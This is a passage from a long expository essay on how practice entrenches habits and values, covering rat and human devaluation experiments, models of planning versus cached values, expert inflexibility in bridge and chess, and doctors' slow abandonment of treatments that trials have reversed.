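Adams and Dickinson devised the standard devaluation test for rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter either lets the rat eat pellets until it is full or makes it sick after it eats them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test what a press is now worth. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that if the rat presses less than it would for food it still wants, it must know that pressing leads to pellets and must be judging the pellets by its present needs.

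Moderately trained rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food pellets it delivers. After extensive training, rats keep pressing, as Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues first showed. Researchers usually conclude that the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press, regardless of what the press leads to.

Drummond and Niv (2024) connect the test with an older dispute between the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and an action, so a rat can learn to press without learning what pressing brings. Tolman thought that the rat learns that pressing brings food, so it will stop if the food loses its value or pressing no longer brings it. Each theory seems to fit a different part of the brain. Daw and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain,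 still adjust to changes in the food's value after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, fail to adjust even after moderate training.

Long training does not always make rats inflexible. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to the value of each food (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*). An action's distance from the food may also matter. In some experiments, overtrained rats kept pressing the lever after the food lost its value but visited the food tray less often. Daw and colleagues call this evidence about distance less persuasive.

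Even when rats persist, habit may not be the reason. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when they were not hungry. After moderate training, they pressed less only if they had already tasted the pellets when not hungry. After longer training, having tasted them made no difference. In a second experiment, this change depended on how much experience the rats had of the pellets while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. Long training had apparently fixed the value of the pellets. This is some of the best evidence that experience can entrench a value, though it comes from rats and concerns food, which a hungry animal hardly treats as only a means to something else.

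### People who press for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) adapted the test for people in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Thirty-two adults lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn chocolates or corn chips, with a different picture and button for each snack. They could press as often as they liked, and a snack became available every ten seconds on average. Half trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half trained six times as long over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the buttons for three minutes, during which no snacks arrived.

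The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had tired of. The three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other snack, even though they too rated it much less pleasant than before.

De Wit and colleagues knew of no other experiment in which longer training had produced this kind of habit in people. Between 2011 and 2016 they tried five times to produce one. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist that was still connected. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal did not persist significantly more than those who had practised twice. Practice also had no clear effect in a version with unpleasant noises, or in a game in which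 people earned coins until a "stock market crash" made some of them worthless.

The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated Tricomi's procedure without the scanner. The table shows how much people's pressing changed between the end of training and the test. The last column subtracts one change from the other, so a larger number means people adjusted more to what they now wanted.

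| Group | Average presses in training | Change for the snack still wanted (per second) | Change for the snack no longer wanted (per second) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| New York, three days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Amsterdam, one day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Amsterdam, three days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If practice had built habits, the difference should have shrunk after three days of training. Instead, it grew slightly in New York and hardly changed in Amsterdam. In both cities, people still pressed a good deal for the snack they no longer wanted, whether they had trained for one day or three.

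The original result may have failed to recur for several reasons. Lying in a noisy scanner may be stressful, and stress may favour habits. The later experimenters also reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks. Tricomi's three-day group had heard this only on the first day, two days before the test, while the one-day group heard it on the day of the test. The original difference could therefore reflect how recently people had heard the instruction. De Wit and colleagues suspect such details are minor.

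They also admit that three days may be too short. In a diary study they cite, people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit, and some took 254. Ten thousand presses in three days are not much like twenty years in a profession, so we can learn little about experts from these failures.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* suggests that longer or more natural training can induce habits. In the study, people played a phone game in their daily lives. Those who trained longer adjusted less when the reward lost its value, as Tricomi's participants had. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay flexible, even though they had trained more and collected more rewards. Experts tend to have both long practice and a strong interest in what they do. If practice makes them persist but interest keeps them flexible, hours of practice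 alone will not predict who persists.

However long the training, the devaluation test also cannot show whether a person persists because of a strong habit or because they are bad at working out what the action now leads to. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often persist in these tests. Brain scans may help to tell these explanations apart. Tricomi and colleagues found that the posterior putamen, part of the dorsolateral striatum, responded more to the pictures as training went on, and Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint that activity there distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control.

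A person may also persist because they still value the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake purposeful actions for habits. For example, someone who is full of corn chips may still want some for later.

In all these tests, the action would still produce its result, but the person no longer wants that result. The clerk in the first section still wants money, but stamping no longer earns any. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to the clerk's situation in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. It reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. The test did not detect habits. People may notice such a change easily, or the training may have been too short to create a habit.

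### Habits that show only in a hurry

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four signals. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they knew the keys, after about 40 trials. Everyone then had to swap the keys for two of the signals. The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when people had to respond quickly, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

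Hardwick and colleagues concluded that people can have a habit ready while they act deliberately, and that it affects what they do only if they have no time to replace it. This would explain why practice had so little effect on de Wit's participants, who mostly had time to think. Other experiments had similar results. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, Luque and colleagues found that people were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value. This delay grew with training but appeared only under time pressure. They still chose correctly, so practice made the old response harder to override but did not make them pursue a worthless outcome.

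Hardwick's participants were trying to press the right key both before and after the swap, and only the link from signal to key was out of date. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared this kind of task directly with a devaluation test. With more time to prepare, people made fewer habitual responses when the keys had changed, but more when the outcome had lost its value. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, habitual responses were significantly more common in the task with changed keys, though this comparison does not adjust for how readily people respond to anything at that speed. The contrast suggests that time pressure exposes stored links between signals and movements, and that we can't assume it exposes stored values too.

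In everyday life, people usually have more than half a second to act, but distraction may have the same effect as a shortage of time. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the example of a professor who walks up to his usual door, perhaps while thinking about his research, even though he knows that builders have closed it. Once he notices, he goes to another door. He loses a minute, but he has not come to value the usual door.

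### When should a stored value take over?

Daw and colleagues explain why an agent might switch from planning to stored values as it gains experience. In their model, a planning system and a caching system each estimate the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the less uncertain system controls the action. Planning is less uncertain early on because it can use each new piece of experience at once to revise the value of every step, while a stored value becomes accurate only after the values of later steps do. But planning makes small errors in working out consequences, and these add up with every step. With enough experience, recalling a value can become more reliable than working it out.

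Suppose that, after *n* occasions, the two kinds of uncertainty are as follows (the numbers are invented, and the formulas are much simpler than the model):

planning = 1 ÷ n + 0.03 × steps to the payment

stored value = 4 ÷ n + 0.04

The terms with *n* represent ignorance that experience removes. The 0.03 is the error in each step of planning, and the 0.04 is the doubt that always remains about a stored value because the world may have changed. For the clerk, stamping is one step away from payment and fetching the form is two steps away.

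| Occasions | Planning whether to stamp | Planning whether to fetch | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.440 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| 150 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

The clerk always decides whether to stamp by planning, but after 150 occasions relies on the stored value to decide whether to fetch. This matches the overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever but adjusted their visits to the food tray. In the model, rats with two actions and two foods stay flexible because their experience is spread over more possibilities, so the stored values remain uncertain for longer.

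With practice, people should therefore rely increasingly on stored values for means that are far from their ends. This prediction assumes that practice doesn't reduce planning errors. If practice halved the error per step to 0.015, planning whether to fetch would always be more certain than the stored value. Stored values would be more certain than planning only for means at least three steps from their ends, and only after 600 occasions.

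Some evidence suggests that planning becomes easier with practice. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) used a game in which people choose twice before they learn whether they have won. Suppose the left button usually leads to a red room and the right button to a blue one. Someone presses left, ends up in the blue room by chance and wins. A person who only stores the values of buttons will then press left again, while a planner will press right, because that usually leads to the blue room. In earlier experiments, people planned less when they were given a second task at the same time, but in this study the second task no longer had that effect after three days of training.

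*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) found that five weekly sessions, totalling 1,005 trials, hardly changed how much people planned in the same game. The two results are compatible, because participants in the earlier study showed the effect of training while also doing a second task. Neither study found that stored values took over with practice. This doesn't decisively count against Daw and colleagues, because their model favours planning when experience quickly goes out of date, and the chances of winning in this game keep changing.

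People seem to weigh the effort of planning as well as its accuracy. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people rely more on habit when planning is more demanding, even when the rewards for accuracy are the same. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues report that people under time pressure plan fewer steps before falling back on stored values (*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, 2016). If training makes planning less tiring, both findings suggest that a practised person could plan further ahead.

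A bigger problem for the theory is evidence that stored values may not be what makes people persist. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that gave the same people the two-choice game and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the game adjusted better in the test, but their reliance on stored values in the game was unrelated to whether they persisted. In the phone-app study, players who learned more from stored values were, if anything, more flexible. Cached values may therefore explain less of human habit than the theory implies.

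### Goals chosen by habit

Daw and colleagues describe a competition between planning an action and relying on its stored value. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people combine the two, using stored values to select a goal and then planning how to reach it. This saves effort because people can plan their route flexibly without considering every goal they might pursue. Cushman and Morris built a reinforcement-learning model of this idea and found that people's choices in a multi-step task fit it.

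Suppose our clerk arrives at work and sets out to get the day's forms stamped, because that has been rewarded so often. The lift is broken, so the clerk takes the stairs. The usual stamp has dried up, so the clerk borrows one from another department. Each step is new and sensible, and the clerk could explain how it helps get the forms stamped. But if nobody pays for stamped forms any more, the clerk is planning for an outdated goal.

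This is the closest that laboratory research comes to a cached instrumental value in people. Such a value is harder to spot because the clerk on the stairs is thinking, unlike the professor at the closed door, who obviously isn't. An observer who took flexible planning as a sign of the right goal would be wrong about the clerk.

The experiment does not show that practice strengthens this tendency, or how soon people would drop a goal after it stopped being rewarded. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the reverse arrangement of habit and planning, in which a person plans at the top level and chooses among stored sequences of actions, as when a driver decides to go home and then changes gear without thinking. Someone organised like this would drop the whole sequence as soon as the goal lost its value. People may well do both, so to predict whether they would persist, we would need to know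 at which level the habit was stored.

### Three reasons to keep stamping

A clerk who keeps stamping forms after the rule has changed could be doing so out of habit, because of an outdated estimate, or because stamping has become valuable to the clerk in itself. A doctor who keeps prescribing a treatment that a trial has discredited may do so for any of the same reasons. The devaluation test can't distinguish these reasons, because the experimenter hides the results of the action. Two further tests would help distinguish them.

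| Reason | After many unpaid forms that the clerk has noticed | If someone moves the stamp to another room |
|---|---|---|
| Habit: the sight of a form triggers stamping | Stops when paying attention, and slips when distracted | Reaches for the old spot, but has no wish to look for the stamp |
| Outdated estimate: the clerk expects stamping to be useful | Stops as the stored value falls | Goes to find it, until the estimate is corrected |
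| Terminal value: the clerk wants forms stamped | Carries on | Goes to find it, and may give something up to do so |

Habits also tend to depend on the setting. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. A person who wanted stale popcorn would have eaten it in either place.

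An outdated estimate is the hardest to distinguish from a terminal value, because someone who learns slowly can look as if they will never learn. A clerk who judges what stamping pays by averaging all past payments may keep stamping long after the payments stop. An observer who stops watching too soon could easily conclude that the clerk values stamping for its own sake.

The psychologist Gordon Allport claimed that motives become independent of their origins. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) gives the example of a man who went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Another example is a good craftsman who does careful work even when neither his income nor other people's praise depends on it, and sometimes when it costs him money. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous, meaning that they persist without the needs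 they once served. Functional autonomy is close to terminalization.

The psychologist David McClelland objected in a 1942 paper, *Functional autonomy of motives as an extinction phenomenon*. Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when reward stops, and it can be very slow. On this view, the banker's longing may be left over from past rewards and slowly fading. It has lasted for years, but that proves little, because he works in an office and may have had no occasion to correct it.

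The sea may also satisfy wants that the banker has today, such as company or a rest from banking. If so, his reason for wanting it has changed, but he still wants it as a means. The craftsman is a better case for Allport, because he does careful work every day and has had many chances to learn that it doesn't pay. But careful work may still bring him self-respect, and he might stop if it didn't. Allport relied on examples like these rather than experiments, so they show how a means could become an end, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow people through years of practice, let them see repeatedly that a means no longer serves any purpose, and then ask what they would give up to keep pursuing it.

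## Do experts lose more than novices when the rules change?

Most people in devaluation tests had practised for no more than a few days, while experts have practised for years. A change in the rules of their work can make some of that practice useless or even harmful. In a study published in 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer.

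Some of the changes affected only what players saw, while others altered the structure of the game. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) says that the experts had more trouble than the novices with a version that changed the bidding procedure. In bridge, two pairs of partners bid by committing to win a certain number of rounds. Partners can't see each other's cards, so experienced players also use their bids as a code to describe their hands. A new procedure could disrupt that code, which would affect experts more than novices who had never learned it.

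According to *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deep changes, while novices had more trouble with the perceptual ones. But the experts still outplayed the novices in the modified game.

### Losing more and staying ahead

Suppose an expert scores 90 under the old rules and 70 under the new ones, while a novice falls from 40 to 35. Suppose also that someone who plays at random would score 30 under either set of rules. (All these figures are invented.)

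| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the old rules | 90 | 40 |
| Score under the new rules | 70 | 35 |
| Points lost | 20 | 5 |
| Share of the score lost | 22% | 12.5% |
| Share of the lead over random play lost | 33% | 50% |

The expert loses four times as many points but remains 35 points ahead, and so is still the better partner. By the last measure, the novice has lost more, because half of what little the novice knew no longer helps. The novice also had only 10 points to lose before falling to random play. A larger drop in points is therefore weak evidence that experts are rigid.

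The contrast between the two kinds of change is better evidence. Perceptual changes did not hurt experts more than novices. If experts lost more only because they had more to lose, those changes should have hurt them more too. Novices seem to have relied on how the game looked, and experts on how it worked.

### Accountants, baseball fans and waitresses

Experts sometimes do worse than novices. Wiley describes a 1991 study in which Marchant and colleagues had expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly.

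This resembles the case of the clerk with the useless stamp, because a deduction is only a means of lowering a tax bill, and the law had stopped it from doing that. But as with the clerk, we can't tell from one mistake whether the cause was habit, an outdated estimate or a terminal value.

Knowledge can also mislead people on a task outside their field. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), 24 students saw three words and had to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some items were designed to mislead people who know baseball. In one, "plate" appeared alone for five seconds, which would make a fan think of "home plate". Then came "broken", which also goes with "home". Only the third word, "shot", ruled out "home", and the answer was "glass".

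Students who knew more about baseball solved 15% of these misleading items (about 9 of 60), while those who knew less solved 40% (about 24 of 60). Each group had twelve students, and each student saw five misleading items. Both groups solved half of the neutral items. The more knowledgeable students also gave more wrong answers related to baseball, but this difference was not statistically significant.

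One result fits less well, because the fans' knowledge didn't help even when baseball pointed to the right answer. They solved 38% of those items, and the others solved 40%. The fans were also hardly experts, since the best of them answered 32 of 45 baseball questions correctly.

Lists of such cases often include a 1995 study by Hecht and Proffitt, which reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. The surface stays level however far the glass tilts. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that people who carry drinks for a living think about the water in relation to the glass, which helps them avoid spills but gives the wrong answer here. Bilalić and colleagues point out that a better-controlled replication in 1997 found the opposite, with people who had more experience handling liquids doing better. The original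 result should therefore carry little weight.

### Cognitive entrenchment

Dane (2010) introduced the term cognitive entrenchment in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* to describe high stability in an expert's schemas. He argues that entrenchment depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention as well as their expertise, so experts can avoid it. For example, an accountant whose tax code changes every year has reason to treat each rule as temporary, and may be less entrenched than an equally skilled accountant whose code has stayed the same for twenty years.

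This would explain why expertise doesn't always bring inflexibility, but the argument is theoretical and the evidence on it is indirect. In *Diagnostic decision-making in anomalous and dynamic environments along the continuum of expertise*, Kam gave 272 people, ranging from first-year psychology students to practising psychologists, cases that began with misleading information, then gave them further details one at a time. People with more expertise changed their diagnoses more flexibly as the details came in.

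Kam's finding counts against the idea that flexibility simply falls as expertise grows. However, Dane's concept is about changing a schema, which is different from changing a diagnosis. A psychologist may switch readily from one disorder to another while reading about a patient, without reconsidering what the disorders are or how to recognise them.

Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, suggest that some people choose to stay entrenched, such as a football coach who keeps to a training method because it is efficient and saves mental effort. They offer propositions for others to test, not evidence. Experts may have more reason than novices to make this choice. Suppose a new method takes 100 hours to learn and then saves an hour a week. An expert who will retire in a year is right to keep the old method. A novice has to learn one of the methods anyway, so if both take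 equally long to learn, choosing the new one takes no extra time. The expert would therefore be slower to adopt the new method, even if both people understood it equally well.

### When a good solution hides a better one

The Einstellung effect is the failure to find a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. Suppose you have jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and need exactly 100. You can fill the largest jug, pour off 21 litres, and then pour off 3 litres twice. Now suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and you need 20. The old method still works, but filling the 23-litre jug and pouring off 3 litres is easier.

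After a few minutes of practice on five problems that required the long method, more than 80% of Luchins's participants kept using it when a shorter one was available. On a later problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the five introductory problems.

Bilalić and colleagues adapted this design for chess players, who have had years of practice. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The smothered mate, a famous sequence, took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the three-move mate. A separate group of 24 weaker players tried only this second version.

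| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

Every player in the stronger group noticed the smothered mate first, so the familiar solution seems to have blocked the better one. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well without the familiar solution present as the stronger players did with it. International masters matched Class A players, and masters matched Class B players, a gap of three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, in both cases. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points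 below an opponent should score only about 0.03 points per game.

The figure of three standard deviations comes from a few players and one position. The third match, between candidate masters and Class C players, adds little, because both groups scored zero, as any weaker players would have. But a second experiment gave similar results with 36 other strong players and four problems in which they had to find the best move. Grandmasters and international masters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players, who saw the problems without the familiar solution, scored 91%, 66% and 47%.

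These figures measure performance on specially chosen problems, not a general loss of playing strength. The effect was still larger than other players expected. Twelve experts who saw both solutions to the first problem predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% and 0% did.

### What players look at

Players who missed the three-move mate had looked for a shorter win, but only for eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate wasn't possible, masters took an average of 44 seconds to find the three-move mate, and candidate masters took two minutes. So some players may have failed because they stopped too soon. Bilalić and colleagues reject this explanation because the players who succeeded hadn't searched for longer than those who failed. But successful players stop when they find the answer, so their times don't show how long the others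 would have needed.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which candidate masters again found the smothered mate and said they were looking for a shorter solution. They believed they were considering alternatives, but they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those they needed for the shorter solution.

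The first idea also had a lasting effect. Experts who had already tried the version with both solutions took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate when it was the only solution, compared with 37 seconds for experts of similar skill who had never seen the earlier version.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tracked the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice chess players. In one problem, a move that looked like the start of a familiar checkmate was good, but a move elsewhere on the board was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at the corner of the board where it was played. The experts who found the better move gradually looked away from that corner.

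In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that people look for another solution when they see one fail, but have no such prompt when it works. If so, experts should be quick to drop a method that fails completely and slow to drop one that still works but is no longer the best. A few attempts were enough to show that the first clerk's stamp earned nothing under the new rule. If the stamp had still earned 6 when another procedure would earn 10, the clerk could have kept using it for years. Doctors may face the same difficulty, because many patients recover whatever the treatment.

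But players reject a bad familiar move only if they can see that it is bad. In one of the four problems in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move loses by force. Only 13% of candidate masters found the right move, the lowest figure for any problem. When the familiar move wasn't available, 50% of Class C players found the right one.

### Is it still the same game?

Bilalić and colleagues object that most earlier studies tested experts on tasks outside their expertise. Changing the rules of bridge creates a new game that nobody is an expert at yet. Knowing a lot about baseball doesn't make someone an expert at word puzzles, and serving drinks doesn't make someone an expert at judging angles.

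The objection is convincing for the word puzzles and the tilted glass. It is weaker for bridge, because the experts kept beating the novices, so much of their knowledge must still have applied. It doesn't work for the accountants, because applying new tax laws is part of their job. A change of rules does take experts partly outside their experience, but that is when we want to know whether they keep doing what used to work.

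The chess problems avoid the objection because the rules stay the same, but for that reason they can't show whether experts keep using a method after it stops working. Players who choose smothered mate still win the game, though they miss a better way to win. Their goal also stays the same throughout, so their failure is evidence about what comes to mind, not about what they value.

The third experiment came closer to a change in circumstances. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw a position in which a well-known plan works, and then one in which a bishop on a different square makes the plan fail. All twelve solved both. In a third position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Most players considered the plan and dismissed it because of the bishop. Four of the five grandmasters eventually chose it, and the other seven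 players all failed. The successful players were dissatisfied with every other plan, so they reexamined the one they had rejected.

Here the players had stored an exception to a rule and kept applying it after the reason for it was gone. A grandmaster's advantage came partly from deliberation, since he had to work out the plan's consequences again to find that the exception no longer held.

### Does the effect peak below the top?

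Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Among players from candidate master upwards, the effect shrank with skill in all three experiments. Some players below candidate master also tried the first problem, and all of them missed the shorter mate. So weaker players did not find the better solution more often than stronger ones at any level.

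The pattern is different if we measure how much the familiar solution lowered each group's success rate. Players below candidate master scored zero when both solutions were present, so their loss equals their success rate without the familiar one. Average players (Class C) lost nothing because they couldn't find the three-move mate in either version. Class B lost 13 percentage points, Class A lost 63 and candidate masters lost all 100. The loss then falls to 82 points for masters, 50 for international masters and zero for grandmasters, assuming that all grandmasters would have solved the version without the familiar solution. The effect therefore peaks at candidate master, well above the average player and well below the top.

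The skill level at which players lose most depends on the difficulty of the problem. In a fifth, easier problem in the second experiment, all the experts found the best move despite the familiar one. Fewer than half of the Class C players did, though all of them found it when the familiar move was removed. People seem to lose most on problems that they can solve only when nothing easier comes to mind. If a problem is hard enough, a familiar move should therefore keep grandmasters from finding the best one too. The first experiment tested only six grandmasters, and the statistical model fitted to all its results puts a typical grandmaster's chance of finding the shorter mate at 64%.

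Experts in other fields may show a similar pattern. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert firefighters made opposite predictions about how a bush fire would spread, depending on how the researchers presented the problem. One senior expert solved a problem that confused all the others. A single person is weak evidence, but the difference between this expert and the others resembles the difference between grandmasters and other masters.

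The strongest players still relied on stored patterns when they escaped the effect. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately in half of all cases, compared with 9% for candidate masters. This is hard to explain with the simplest form of Logan's race between memories, in which the most practised response should always come to mind first. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the best players' patterns include small details that distinguish the rare position where an unusual move works. When these players noticed the familiar move first, they nearly always found the better one within seconds, probably because they had seen similar solutions before.

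More experience can therefore make people more flexible if it has already included the exceptions. Chess players can learn these exceptions because the rules never change, so a rare solution that is correct today was also correct in thousands of earlier games. The bridge study compared only experts and novices, so it can't show whether the best players would have adapted more easily than ordinary experts. But no amount of play could have taught any of them the exceptions to a rule that Frensch and Sternberg had just invented.

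## Why do doctors keep using treatments that trials have shown not to work?

Doctors often face a change of rules in their ordinary work. They use a treatment to help patients recover, and a clinical trial may then show that it doesn't. This puts them in much the same position as the clerk whose stamp stopped earning money, except that their treatment may never have worked.

### How often trials overturn established treatments

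A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice works no better than a lesser treatment or no treatment. One example is surgery to trim torn knee cartilage, which more than 465,000 people in the United States have each year, by one estimate. A 2013 trial compared this operation with physical therapy in people who also had arthritis. After six months, the two groups' scores for physical function differed by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

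*A decade of reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. This percentage is lower partly because it includes trials of new treatments; among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar count in cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4%.

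We can't infer from these figures that 24% or 40% of medicine is useless, because researchers probably test the practices they doubt more often than the ones they trust. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, even if few doctors did. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of their reversals, and for the rest the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. But reversals are common enough that doctors need a way to deal with them. Heart disease alone accounted for 80 in 15 years, or about five a year.

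### Blood sugar in intensive care

In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that surgical patients in intensive care were less likely to die if staff kept their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. Critical care organisations then pushed hospitals to adopt this target for all intensive care patients, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. In 2006, the Leuven researchers failed to repeat their result in non-surgical patients. In 2009, a larger trial called NICE-SUGAR found that controlling blood sugar this tightly increased deaths.

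In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the first trial, 17.2% of patients had tightly controlled blood sugar on their first day. After it, the share grew every three months by 1.7% of its previous value, a rate that would have brought it to about 28% by 2009. The share didn't fall after the NICE-SUGAR trial.

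The measure is rough, because some patients stay within the range without treatment. But the share of patients with dangerously low blood sugar, a known risk of insulin, did fall immediately after NICE-SUGAR, by 22%. Staff can see low blood sugar on a meter within hours, but they can't see a slightly higher death rate at the bedside. Doctors may have corrected the harm they could see and kept the target, much as the chess players rejected a familiar move when they could see that it lost.

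Some units had never adopted intensive insulin treatment, so they had no practice to abandon after the NICE-SUGAR trial. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that none of the 49 units studied had used the treatment even before the trial, and that patients' blood sugar levels rose slightly afterwards.

### An artery that no longer needs opening

Cardiologists can open a blocked artery with a balloon and usually leave a small mesh tube, called a stent, to keep it open. In 2006, the Occluded Artery Trial found that this did not help patients whose artery was still completely blocked more than a day after a heart attack. The next year, American guidelines advised against the procedure for these patients. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician (2011), Deyell, Buller and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of National Clinical Guideline Recommendations for Revascularization*, identified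 28,780 patients in a national registry and found that the rate of these late procedures had not declined.

The cardiologist Judith Hochman, who led the trial, told Physician's Weekly that doctors had favoured late stenting largely because of experimental and observational data. Gurm (2011) explains in *Impact of Revascularization Clinical Guideline Recommendations on US Clinical Practice* that many studies had linked an open artery to better outcomes after a heart attack. An open artery is good because it keeps heart muscle alive, but after a day much of that muscle may already have died. A cardiologist who had learned to value open arteries from early cases could easily carry that value over to late ones as a cached instrumental value.

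But a commentary on an NEJM blog gives other reasons for such procedures: hospitals have the equipment, doctors have the training, and both get paid. We can't tell from the registry figures which of these mattered.

### What doctors dropped quickly

*Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* covers 1,150 admissions for septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection, at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London between 2005 and 2013. Doctors there quickly stopped using activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, after a trial called PROWESS-SHOCK found no benefit. However, the drug came off the market at about the same time, so doctors would have had to stop anyway.

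Steroids are a fairer test of whether doctors will give up a treatment by choice, because they could still prescribe them. The same hospital reduced its use of steroids for septic shock after an unfavourable trial. Its patients' average blood sugar also rose gradually between the second Leuven trial and NICE-SUGAR, which suggests that staff were controlling it less tightly before the evidence of harm appeared. This was one teaching hospital that had adopted international sepsis guidelines early and audited its own practice, so others may have been slower.

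### Beta-blockers and reasonable doubt

Trials in the early 1980s found that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, saved lives after heart attacks, and doctors have prescribed them ever since. But doctors are now much better at reopening arteries quickly, so the drugs may no longer help.

The 2024 REDUCE-AMI trial tested beta-blockers in heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and the drugs did not reduce deaths or further heart attacks (Jernberg, 2026, *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*). American guidelines acknowledged the trial in 2025 but left their recommendations unchanged. In June 2026, *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Chinnatambi, Sakowski and colleagues) reported that most guidelines still recommended routine use.

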